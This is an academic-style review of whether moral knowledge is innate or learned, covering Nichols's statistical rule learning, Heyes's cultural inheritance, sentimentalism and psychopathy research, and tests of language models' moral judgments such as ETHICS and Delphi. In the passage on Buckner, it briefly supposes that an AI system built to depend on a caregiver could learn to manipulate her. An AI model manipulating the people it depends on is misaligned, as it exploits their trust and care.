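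Prinz says a nativist who argues from universal moral rules to innate ones has to show that there are such rules, that nothing else plausibly explains them, and that the inborn machinery behind them is specific to morality. He finds little evidence of a universal ban on harming the innocent, the obvious candidate for such a rule. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from another village, and women cheered when he came home. In parts of highland New Guinea, homicide accounted for 20 to 35% of recorded male deaths. One can save the rule by adding "unless there is an overriding reason", but if cultures can count almost anything as such a reason, the rule forbids almost nothing.

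Cultures may agree on some moral rules because they face the same problems. Most cultures also have fire and clothing, but nobody thinks clothing is innate. A society whose members could attack each other at will would not last long, so it is unsurprising that societies restrict violence. People's dislike of seeing others in pain is also weak evidence that morality is innate. Prinz suggests that a scream may be stressful because it signals danger, as a snake does, and that our concern for others may grow out of a general fondness for company.

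Nativists can answer the point about headhunters fairly easily. Hauser, Young and Cushman agree that flat prohibitions such as "killing is wrong" won't capture the variation between cultures. They expect to find the universals in how people analyse acts, so a community that saw no moral difference between murder and a hunting accident would count against their view much more than one that admired headhunting. The matched trolley cases are also relevant to the charge of emptiness. If people only asked whether a harm's good effects outweighed its bad ones, they should judge Ned and Oscar alike, but on average they judge them slightly differently.

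The objection that shared moral judgments could come from shared problems is harder for the nativist to answer. No obvious problem of social life calls for a distinction between Ned and Oscar, which gives the nativist some support. But the effect is small, so it is weak evidence for an inborn faculty.

The argument also requires machinery specific to morality, and most of the steps in Mikhail's analysis are not specific to it. Anyone who follows the plot of a heist film has to order events, trace causes and distinguish what the thieves intend from what they merely foresee. If general intelligence can do all of this, the innate moral part shrinks to the rules applied at the end, such as the ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. Those rules are short enough that a child might be able to learn them.

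### What a learner without the innate part would lack

How much a learner without an inborn moral faculty would miss depends on its evidence. The nativist argument concerns a child's experience. A learner that had read the moral judgments of millions of people might reproduce the effects of an inborn faculty without having one, which complicates testing nativism on language models. If the learner's evidence were more like a child's, the theories would predict different gaps in its moral knowledge.

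If Mikhail is right, the learner should judge familiar cases correctly but make mistakes on new ones that have the same outcomes and differ only in structure. It would treat Ned and Oscar alike, or distinguish them for an irrelevant reason, such as the wording of the story. Hauser, Young and Cushman point out that inborn principles make a language easier to learn by restricting which languages are possible. By the same reasoning, a learner with no moral grammar should find inhuman moralities as easy to learn as human ones. It could learn, for example, that harming people is wrong only when they are standing to your left.

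According to Haidt's theory, children pick up concerns such as loyalty and purity from modest evidence because they are innately ready to learn them. A learner without that readiness could still acquire these concerns, but more slowly, and would depend on how often and how clearly other people expressed each one. Its worst gaps would therefore be in matters that people feel strongly about but seldom discuss.

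Prinz's view does not imply this kind of gap, because he thinks people have no innate faculty specific to morality that a learner could lack. A learner might still do badly without the emotions and sociability that Prinz thinks people build morality from.

Sripada and Stich's model suggests that the learner might also struggle to tell norms from habits. Most people carry umbrellas in the rain, for example, but nobody resents someone who doesn't. With enough evidence, the learner could distinguish the two and list a community's norms as accurately as a visiting anthropologist, but it would have no inborn motive to follow them or to mind when others didn't.

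## How moral rules could be learned by statistical inference

Nichols (2021) disputes the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus in *Rational rules*. He argues that when several rules fit a child's evidence, ordinary statistics gives her reason to prefer some of them over others. This is meant to explain why people take many rules to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen, and why they expect new rules to work the same way. Nichols also uses statistical learning to explain why people assume an action is permitted if no rule forbids it, and why they treat some rules as universal and others as local.

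On this view, children don't do these calculations consciously, and their learning is rational only in the sense that their beliefs fit their evidence. A child could reason correctly from what her elders condemn and still learn a bad rule.

### The size principle

The basic idea comes from research on how children learn words. Theresa Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a made-up word. They took it to mean dogs in general after hearing it applied to one Dalmatian, but only Dalmatians after hearing it applied to three. Both meanings fit the three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

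May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the same reasoning with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times without getting anything above five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the most likely. It produces any particular sequence of 12 such rolls with probability (1/6)^12, compared with (1/10)^12 for the ten-sided die, so the rolls favour the six-sided die by about 460 to 1.

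In general, suppose a hypothesis h covers |h| kinds of event, and someone draws n examples from them at random. The probability of getting those examples if h is true, called the likelihood, is

(1/|h|)^n

If h doesn't cover every example, its likelihood is zero. Because n is an exponent, each new example multiplies the advantage of a smaller hypothesis over a larger one, provided both fit all the examples. This is called the size principle. It isn't specific to morality. Psychologists also use it to model how infants learn patterns in strings of nonsense syllables, as *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes.

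Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that children use the principle to interpret moral rules. Suppose a child is learning a rule about hurting people, and that the rule has two possible readings (the numbers here are invented). On the narrow reading, it covers four kinds of event: hitting, pushing, biting and pinching. On the wide reading, it covers ten, because it also includes six ways of allowing someone to get hurt. Four of the six are standing by while another child hits, pushes, bites or pinches someone. The other two are failing to warn a playmate about a wet step and leaving him stuck in a hedge. So far the child has heard adults scold someone for hitting, for pushing and for biting.

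The probability of these three examples is (1/4)^3, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/10)^3, or 1/1,000, under the wide one. The examples are therefore about 15.6 times as likely under the narrow rule. By Bayes' rule, the child should multiply this ratio by her initial odds in favour of the narrow rule. If she began by thinking the wide rule three times as likely, she should now think the narrow one about 5.2 times as likely.

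| Scoldings so far | Likelihood, narrow rule | Likelihood, wide rule | Odds for narrow rule, starting even | Odds for narrow rule, starting at 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for doing | 1/4 | 1/10 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Two for doing | 1/16 | 1/100 | 6.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Three for doing | 1/64 | 1/1,000 | 15.6 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| Three for doing, one for allowing | 0 | 1/10,000 | 0 | 0 |

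The last row shows what happens if her father then scolds her for watching her brother pinch the baby. The narrow rule doesn't forbid that, so only the wide rule remains. The change would be less drastic if she allowed for the occasional unfair scolding, as a sensible learner would. Suppose she thinks one scolding in a hundred is for something the rule doesn't forbid, and that such mistakes are spread evenly over the six kinds of allowing. If she started with even odds, this one scolding would move her from about 15 to 1 for the narrow rule to about 4 to 1 for the wide one. On this account, she distinguishes doing from allowing because of what she has heard, and she would stop if she heard something different.

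### What the calculation assumes

The calculation works only if the child treats the scoldings as a random sample of what the rule forbids. Lopez says that learners expect examples to be random and representative. But suppose the child watches whatever happens in the playground and hears an adult comment on it. Under both rules, the adult would condemn a push, so hearing the adult condemn one favours neither rule. Seeing an adult say nothing when another child stands by would favour the narrow rule. So if scoldings aren't a random sample of what the rule forbids, children have to learn from what adults see and don't condemn.

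The size principle can also favor a rule that is too narrow. A rule against only hitting, pushing and biting fits the same scoldings as the rule against doing harm, but it covers just three kinds of event. Its likelihood is therefore 1/27, higher than the broader rule's 1/64. Yet the child shouldn't conclude that pinching is fine. To avoid that conclusion, she must start with some preference for rules that follow natural categories, such as hurting someone, over arbitrary lists. The size principle doesn't supply this preference. Word learners need a similar one, so it may not be specific to morality.

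According to May, everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis by Wright and Bartsch which suggests that young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules, and that what they do get is mostly "no!" or "don't!" This is roughly the evidence in the example, a handful of prohibitions aimed at the child's own acts. But the analysis covered only two children, as *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) points out, so we can't infer much from it about children in general.

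### Side effects and outsiders

Nichols explains the distinction between intended and foreseen harm in the same way. In May's example, a pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that this will make her cry. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so if adults condemn only intended ones, the size principle favours a rule against intended ones alone.

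Children also get into trouble for side effects, though, such as waking the baby with a drum. May notes that many of the ways adults wrong each other are omissions or side effects too, including unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accept this, because children given evidence for a wide rule should learn a wide rule. But his account then predicts a general distinction between means and side effects only if few enough of the scoldings children hear are for side effects.

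The principle might also explain why people apply some rules only to certain groups. The Mbuti, for example, reportedly thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists attribute such rules to a tribal bias. Partington and colleagues tested whether people could instead learn them from statistical evidence.

The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into two made-up groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item of clothing, such as a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants had to work out who else was breaking the rule. The researchers varied the chosen group's share of the population. If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, it would be odd for all four offenders to come from a group that made up 20% of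 the island, but not from one that made up 80%.

When the group made up 20% of the island, adults restricted the rule to that group in 54% of usable trials. The figure fell to 45% when the group made up half the island, 43% when it made up 80%, and 19% when it was the only group there. The researchers then ran the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds also took group size into account. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever the group's size, although their own descriptions of the rule showed some sensitivity to the evidence.

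The adults' judgments changed in the predicted direction, but much less than the size principle implies. If participants started with even odds and treated the four offenders as a random sample, they should have favoured the restricted rule by 625 to 1 (5^4) when the group was 20% of the population and by 2.4 to 1 when it was 80%. A strict Bayesian would almost always have restricted the rule at 20%, but the adults did so about half the time. The researchers' model comparison also found that adults and children applied rules to everyone more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. People may start with a strong preference for inclusive rules, or they may not have treated the examples as a random sample.

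The children's results are also awkward for the account because the same paper cites evidence that children have a subtle grasp of normative rules by age three. If children learn the scope of rules by this kind of inference, we would expect to see it clearly before age seven. However, the scope of a rule about ribbons may be harder to work out than the problems three-year-olds solve.

### Learning what to expect of new rules

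In earlier research by Nichols and colleagues, participants saw just one violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome. They inferred that the rule was act-based, meaning that it prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it. In the invented example about hurting people, a single scolding favours the narrow rule by only 2.5 to 1. So the participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence, as a nativist would predict.

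Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this expectation too. They call it an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a generalisation about generalisations. Suppose someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour. After drawing one blue marble from a new bag, they can reasonably guess that the rest are blue. Similarly, someone who has learned mostly act-based rules can expect the next one to be act-based. If they start at 9 to 1 in favour of an act-based rule, they will reach 22.5 to 1 after one scolding.

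In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome as well as causing it. When they then learned a new rule, those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, three consequence-based rules affected people's expectations more than one did. In the third, participants saw example laws that punished people either for their acts or for accidents, and those who saw the laws about accidents were more likely to interpret a new rule as covering accidents.

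This shows that a few examples can shift the expectation, which is hard to reconcile with a rigid innate constraint, but it doesn't show that the expectation was originally learned. A person could be born expecting act-based rules and revise that expectation after seeing evidence. To tell whether the expectation is innate or learned, researchers would need to study children who have learned very few rules, or people who grew up in a community where most rules are consequence-based.

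### Silence and disagreement

Rules leave most actions unmentioned, so a learner also needs a default assumption about whether those actions are allowed. People usually assume that they may do anything no rule forbids. Mikhail's moral grammar includes this as a principle, whereas Nichols thinks people can learn it by considering how a helpful teacher would choose what to tell them. A teacher who forbids only a few things can list those more quickly than everything that is allowed. Swimmers who see signs forbidding running and diving therefore assume that they may float. In an exam, a list of permitted items that mentions pens and a ruler suggests that phones are banned. Paladino (2023) explains that, on Nichols's theory, people who hear only prohibitions should assume that everything else is allowed, and people who hear only permissions should assume that everything else is forbidden.

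Learners also have to work out whether a rule applies everywhere. In a comparison May borrows from the book, a child in Australia learns that July is a winter month and may think this is true everywhere, until she notices people in films calling it a summer month. The easiest explanation is that both sides are right about where they live. Nichols thinks people similarly use consensus to judge how widely a moral claim applies, and that this is why they treat "stealing is wrong" as universal and "don't marry your cousin" as more local.

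The inference involves a trade-off between fit and flexibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learner hears from ten people, each from a different community. If an act is universally wrong, each person has a 95% chance of saying so. If its wrongness depends on the community, each is equally likely to call it wrong or fine. When all ten call the act wrong, the probability of this result is about 0.6 under the universal hypothesis and 0.001 under the local one, so the evidence favours universality by roughly 600 to 1. If six call it wrong and four call it fine, the evidence favours the local hypothesis by about 200 to 1. The local hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over every pattern of answers, so it assigns little to unanimous agreement.

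In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a claim was universally true. The drawback of relying on consensus is that a learner surrounded by people who all think husbands may open their wives' letters will rationally conclude that this is universally true.

### Mikhail's objections

Mikhail, whose moral grammar the account is meant to replace, has praised the book's originality but thinks it fails to explain how children acquire morality. He complains, among other things, that it takes too much for granted. A child can't compare a rule against intentional harm with a rule against foreseen harm unless she already has the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause. She also needs the concept "wrong", a set of candidate rules and the statistical methods for choosing between them. Nichols admits that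 the theory doesn't explain where these concepts come from.

An empiricist about morality can accept that the concepts of agent, intention and cause could be innate, because they aren't specific to morality and so wouldn't count as innate moral knowledge. This would still be a setback for a thoroughgoing empiricist like Buckner. The concept "wrong" is a bigger problem. Perhaps children start with the broader idea of something being against the rules, which also applies to bedtimes and board games. The ribbon experiments measured only this broader idea, so they don't show how breaking a rule comes to seem wrong. Nichols argues that people are built to follow rules in general, so representing a rule automatically brings some motivation to follow it. Paladino notes that Nichols concedes this goes beyond the evidence.

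Mikhail also thinks the rules in the experiments are far too simple. The rules children eventually acquire include prohibitions of murder, assault, theft, fraud and unreasonable risks, a duty to rescue, excuses such as duress and mistakes of fact, and justifications such as self-defence. The size principle might handle some of this. For example, if adults condemn only unprovoked hitting, the principle favours a rule that doesn't forbid hitting in self-defence. But deciding whether a risk is unreasonable means comparing it with the benefits and with other available actions, which is more than choosing between a smaller and a larger set of events.

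In the trolley case Switch, a rule against intended killing permits the bystander to turn the train. But it also permits a driver to run someone over, as a foreseen side effect, to get to work on time. People judge that wrong, so the learner also needs the doctrine of double effect's requirement that the good outweigh the harm. An empiricist could reply that children separately learn to weigh goods against harms and then combine this with the narrow rule, but would then have to show how they do so and from what evidence.

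Mikhail's remaining objection is that showing how children could learn rules doesn't show that they do learn them that way. Against the claim that no general learner could acquire moral distinctions from so little evidence, a possible route is a good answer. But nativists usually say that learning theories are improbable given what we know about moral development, and this calls for evidence about real children. Simulations don't provide it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), software agents learned most of a community's norms within 300 steps, though they also picked up norms that nobody was following. (May suggests that AI systems could help test the account, if they learn from the evidence children get.)

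### Morality as a cultural inheritance

Heyes, who has no sympathy for moral nativism, agrees with Mikhail on this last point. Modelling and laboratory experiments can show how children might learn morality, but only observing their daily lives can show how they do, and Heyes wants more such observation. Heyes also thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the difference between learning about people and learning from them. A child learns about faces by looking at people, whatever those people know. When she learns to read, she learns from people, and they can't teach her if they are illiterate, because what she learns depends on what they already know.

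If children learn morality from others, communities can pass down solutions that no individual could have worked out. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and children in West Africa learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil it until it is safe. Someone trying to discover the process alone would probably die before succeeding. Moral rules might accumulate in a similar way, as groups keep teaching the useful ones.

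Adults can teach morality without meaning to. Heyes says that it can "leak" from them through their emotional reactions and choice of words. In a study by Chalik and Rhodes, parents talked with their four-year-olds about a picture book. They were equally likely to say that people should help members of their own group and outsiders, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group should get help, probably without realizing it. A recording of such talk could contain few explicit rules and still carry a lot of moral information, which is another reason to doubt that children's evidence is poor.

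Nichols puts much more weight on adults telling children the rules, and thinks that learning from rewards and punishments can't explain moral judgment by itself. May suspects that children need both. Parents say "don't lie" but rarely explain the exceptions, so a child may learn about white lies partly because nobody punishes them. Heyes adds that animals often keep up a behaviour long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were irregular. A girl whose father only sometimes sees her share her toys might therefore keep sharing when he isn't there, though that isn't the same as understanding a general norm of sharing.

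In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) develops this into an alternative to Sripada and Stich's innate mechanism for acquiring norms. Heyes proposes that people genetically inherit general processes, such as learning from reward. Through social interaction in childhood, they then build explicit ways of thinking about norms from more general abilities to reason and to understand other minds. Heyes calls a mental process built this way a "cognitive gadget". The gadget is specific to norms, unlike Nichols's general-purpose inference, but it is inherited culturally rather than genetically. If Heyes is right, evidence that adults have mental processes specialised for norms would not show that any of those processes are innate.

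### Where new rules come from

A child who learns well from testimony will end up with roughly the rules of the people around her, which leaves moral reform unexplained. Nichols says the account is consistent with moving people towards more inclusive moralities by giving them different evidence. But the evidence in the theory consists mainly of what parents or society count as a violation, and May objects that this isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. People also copy others whom they trust, which could spread a new moral view but doesn't explain how the first person came to hold it.

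May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people. Polls suggest that attitudes changed across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the change can't be mainly due to younger parents teaching their children different rules. May thinks a larger factor was people discovering that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay. They then found it hard to respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting gay people in general. This kind of reasoning doesn't look much like estimating the scope of a rule from a sample of violations.

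Other theories give reform a larger role. *Resource rational contractualism*, for instance, proposes that people create, update and override rules by searching for mutually beneficial agreements with limited time and mental effort. People can also learn from how their choices turn out. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 participants a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever approach had produced better results. No one had to tell them which approach was right, but they had to recognise some consequences as better than others, and the size principle doesn't explain how they could do that.

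## Whether moral concepts depend on feeling and upbringing

The older empiricists thought people recognise some outcomes as better than others because of how they feel about them. Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgments depend on emotions such as compassion and indignation, in a way that judgments about geography or arithmetic don't. If sentimentalists are right, a learner that feels nothing might never acquire moral concepts, however much evidence it had.

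### Hume, Smith and de Grouchy

David Hume asks us to examine any vicious act and look for the fact that makes it vicious. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object," he writes in a passage quoted in May's *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*. In his view, we find the vice only when we look into ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

People also disapprove of cruelty that harms only strangers. Hume explained this by sympathy. Railton (2017) writes in *Moral Learning* that Humean sympathy gives us a simulated experience of being in someone else's position, so we come to approve of whatever tends to benefit people in general. Hume thought this required no innate moral principles.

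Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role. In his account, we can't feel other people's feelings directly, so we imagine ourselves in their situation, and we learn to judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Sophie de Grouchy, whose French translation of Smith appeared in 1798 with her own *Letters on Sympathy*, thought Smith had not explained where sympathy comes from. She traced it to infancy, when a baby's comfort depends almost entirely on the person who looks after it, so how that person is doing matters to the baby long before it can think about them. As the child grows, memory and imagination extend this concern to other people, whose pains resemble pains the child has had.

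Buckner, whose list of general faculties includes empathy, adds that newborns can't yet tell their own bodies from their caregiver's. They share her feelings without having to infer them, and her calm soothes them. They also affect her feelings, since their crying upsets her.

According to Buckner, a deep learning network can learn to predict that a person will cry, but it still lacks an early history of sharing anyone's distress or depending on anyone's care. He suggests giving AI systems moral sentiments that develop through this kind of early experience. In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Rushing and Herrmann reply that the proposal needs more detail before it can guide an engineer. The engineer would have to decide what the system should need, and from whom, and make sure that this need grew into concern for the caregiver, because a dependent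 system could learn to manipulate her instead.

Research on infants gives de Grouchy some support. Railton cites evidence that, at nine to ten months, babies who see someone in distress begin to attend less to their own upset and more to the other person. In their second year, they increasingly try to console or help. Among adults, those who mainly become distressed themselves when they see others in distress are more likely to withdraw when helping requires sacrifice than those who feel concern for the other person.

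### Three claims about feeling

The claim that morality depends on feeling could mean that a learner needs feelings to acquire moral concepts, that feelings are part of having those concepts, or that people need feelings to act on them. The first could be true even if the second is false. Similarly, a person may need sight to learn what yellow looks like, but she keeps the concept if she later goes blind.

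The claim about action is separate from the other two. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with these traits differ from others in what they would choose to do, but not in their moral judgments. Even if a machine needed something like inborn social drives to act well, it might still have moral concepts without them. The other two claims challenge the earlier optimistic argument at the step where a language model is supposed to acquire those concepts.

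### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse and empathy. If psychopaths turned out not to understand right and wrong, that would be evidence that moral concepts depend on feeling.

Psychologists have mostly looked for this with the moral/conventional task, in which participants hear about transgressions and say whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Young children typically say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting isn't. According to Blair, they start to draw this distinction at 39 months.

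Blair proposed that signs of distress normally trigger a mechanism that inhibits aggression, and that children need this mechanism to learn that harming people is a special kind of wrong. Psychopaths supposedly lack it, so they should treat the two kinds of transgression alike. (This would be an awkward victory for empiricists. A mechanism that responds to distress by inhibiting aggression is nearly as specialised as Buckner's fly detector.)

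In 1995 Blair reported that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths treated moral and conventional rules alike. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong whatever the authorities said, rather than that hitting would be fine with permission. Blair attributed this to the prisoners wanting to seem reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths regard every rule as moral.

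Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove offenders' incentive to impress. They asked 109 offenders to sort a list of acts, telling them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

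Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked what the prisoners themselves thought, whereas the later task in effect asked them to predict what most people think. Knowing that exactly half the acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. And offenders who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy did tend to perform worse, as one would expect if offenders fell back on their own judgment when they couldn't work out the expected answer.

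A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found only a small, though statistically significant, relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. The difference may be larger in some areas. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, and found that psychopathy affected judgments about causing emotional distress. Levy also cites studies using Haidt's five foundations, in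 which psychopaths scored lower on harm and fairness but at or near normal levels on authority, loyalty and purity. A sentimentalist who puts empathy first would predict this, though a low score on harm may mean only that someone cares less about harm.

The task is a crude measure of moral understanding. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, yet hitting people is still a moral matter. Psychopaths are also not a good test case for a learner with no feelings, because most have some feelings and all grew up hearing other people talk about harm. Still, if moral concepts required normal empathy, we would expect the difference to be larger.

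### The rationalist reply

May defends a form of moral rationalism in which moral judgment depends on reasoning, much of it unconscious, and emotions at most help the reasoning along. On this view, psychopaths are bad evidence for sentimentalism because their problems go well beyond feeling and tend to include a poor attention span, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment. May retells the case of a burglar who showed poor judgment as well as a lack of compassion. He found an old man at home, beat him unconscious for not keeping quiet, and then napped on the sofa until the police woke him.

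Cases of brain damage help distinguish acquiring moral concepts from having them. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner underside of the frontal lobe, helps people use gut feelings in decisions. Adults who injure it often struggle to decide anything, even which apples to buy. One patient, Elliot, remained intelligent after an operation that damaged this area but lost his job because he couldn't manage his time. Yet such patients usually give normal answers about what someone ought to do in a hypothetical case. They seem to have kept their moral concepts while losing much of the feeling that used to guide their choices. This counts against the claim that such feeling is part of having the concepts.

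Damage early in life, by contrast, can seriously impair moral learning, according to Railton. This fits the claim that people need feelings to acquire moral concepts but doesn't establish it, because the damaged region also supports learning from reward and punishment in general. A child with this damage may lack sympathy or may have trouble learning from any kind of experience.

May also argues that feeling is not special to morality. People with Capgras syndrome see a familiar face without the usual sense of familiarity, and conclude that an impostor has replaced their wife or mother. If even recognising one's mother involves feeling, then feeling in moral judgment is no reason to set morality apart. Full-blown moral emotions often seem to come after the judgment. In brain-wave studies, people appeared to judge an act immoral a few milliseconds before they judged it disgusting.

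May concedes that updated versions of sentimentalism might also fit this evidence. But if feeling contributes to moral thought mainly by marking some things as important, a machine might do that in another way. May thinks rationalists should expect an android with general learning abilities to acquire moral judgment by living among social creatures, although it would probably also need some goals or desires.

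### Railton's model of who gets hurt

Railton combines parts of both views. He thinks children learn morality with general abilities, by building a model of how actions affect everyone concerned. He compares this to how rats learn a maze. A rat's brain represents the maze from where the rat is standing, but it also builds a map that doesn't depend on any viewpoint. While the rat rests, its brain runs through routes on this map, including shortcuts the rat has never taken.

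A child needs a similar map of the people around her. If an adult plays favourites and she is the current favourite, her own rewards would teach her only that he is nice. She would have to model how he treats everyone to learn that he is unfair, which is useful to know because his favourite may change. To predict what people will do, she also has to represent what helps and hurts them as they experience it. The resulting map is fairly impartial and general, and it doesn't depend on what authorities say. Railton takes these to be some of the features that mark a moral point of view.

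Simple reward conditioning instead attaches a value to an action in a situation, based on how much reward the action has brought, without storing why. Railton always switches on the light when he goes down to his cellar, even when the bulb has burned out and he is on his way to replace it, because the stored value of flipping the switch hasn't changed. But his model of the situation lets him see immediately that he needs to fetch a new bulb from the cupboard.

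The psychologist Fiery Cushman has used stored values to explain why people refuse to push the man in Footbridge. On his account, shoving people has nearly always turned out badly, so the idea of it feels wrong even when it would save five lives. Railton doubts that this is the whole explanation, and asked his students about another case. A suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus, and the only way to save five passengers is to push a large man, who is getting off the bus, into the bomber, killing both. Of 42 students, 70% said they should push, though a stored aversion to shoving should have applied here too. Railton admits that this was an informal classroom poll, and the two cases differ in many other ways.

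Better evidence for the model comes from children who become vegetarians in meat-eating families, some from about the age of six. They cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. They can't have worked out that eating meat is wrong from what their elders condemn, and nobody at home was rewarding them for giving it up. A child with a model of who gets hurt could reach that conclusion by noticing that animals can be hurt too.

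Railton also relies on the early experiments with helpers and hinderers, which the later 37-laboratory study failed to confirm. A more basic difficulty is that an accurate model of what hurts people is equally useful to a bully. Railton answers that empathy leads us to treat other people's pain as bad in itself, because when we simulate it, we mostly reproduce its unpleasantness, with less of the sensory detail. So even in this account of general learning, feeling plays a part, and a language model would need a substitute for it.

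### What text can supply

Prinz compares a moral judge without emotions to someone blind from birth who says that ripe bananas are yellow. The statement is true, but it relies on what other people have seen. A language model's judgment that an act is cruel would similarly rely on what the people who wrote its training text have felt.

How much of that feeling gets into text is partly an empirical question. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Four models from OpenAI and Google rated the same words on 18 features. Seven were "non-sensorimotor", such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The other eleven were about how much people experience a thing through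 a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body.

The models matched people best on non-sensorimotor features and worst on movement. Models agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

Emotional features were among those the models recovered. The models matched human ratings most closely on valence (how good or bad something is). On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. GPT-3.5 reached its score after training only on text, without pictures of smiling or crying faces. Both models scored about 0.64 for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is) and slightly less for dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). The arousal result was less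 secure, because agreement fell to 0.47 and 0.43 on a second set of human ratings.

The study counted interoception, the sense of what is going on inside one's own body, as a sensory feature. The researchers acknowledge its connection with emotion, and feelings such as dread are closely tied to a racing heart or a tight stomach. Three of the four models agreed with people on this feature much less than people agreed with each other, while GPT-4 came close to the level of agreement between people. The models date from 2023, but the researchers found a similar overall pattern in the later DeepSeek-V3.

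These ratings have the same limitation that Levy found in the test of offenders. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how people experience each word. High scores therefore show that text contains enough information for a model to predict people's emotional responses to words, but not that the model has such responses.

Valence isn't enough for a moral concept either. Wildfires and cruelty are both bad, but as May points out, a wildfire isn't morally wrong. To apply "cruel", a learner also has to work out what someone did, why, and what it was like for the victim. Text describes all of this at length, and a model can infer from a story that a child who has stopped eating is unhappy. This puts it in a better position than Prinz's comparison suggests, since a blind person can't usually work out the colour of an unfamiliar fruit by touch.

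The lack of feeling would matter more for harms that people have suffered but not yet put into words. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, many women knew from how it felt that something was wrong with the way their bosses treated them. A model trained on everything written until then would have had to infer the wrong from more general ideas about coercion, or piece it together from any letters and diaries that described it.

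## How well language models judge moral cases

Researchers can test what language models have learned about morality from text by giving them moral cases and comparing their answers with people's. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built one of the first large tests, ETHICS, in 2020. It contains thousands of short scenarios, most of them clear-cut. The model judges some by everyday standards of right and wrong, and others in terms of justice, duty, virtue or people's well-being. It scores a point when it gives the same answer as the people who labelled the scenario.

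### Delphi

A team based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington then tried to teach a language model, Delphi, morality directly by fine-tuning it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, some from ETHICS. Most of the judgments came from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

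*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on cases it hadn't seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgments from the same sources in the same format. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from learning how these labellers tended to answer. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments, so the underlying model must already have learned most of what it needed.

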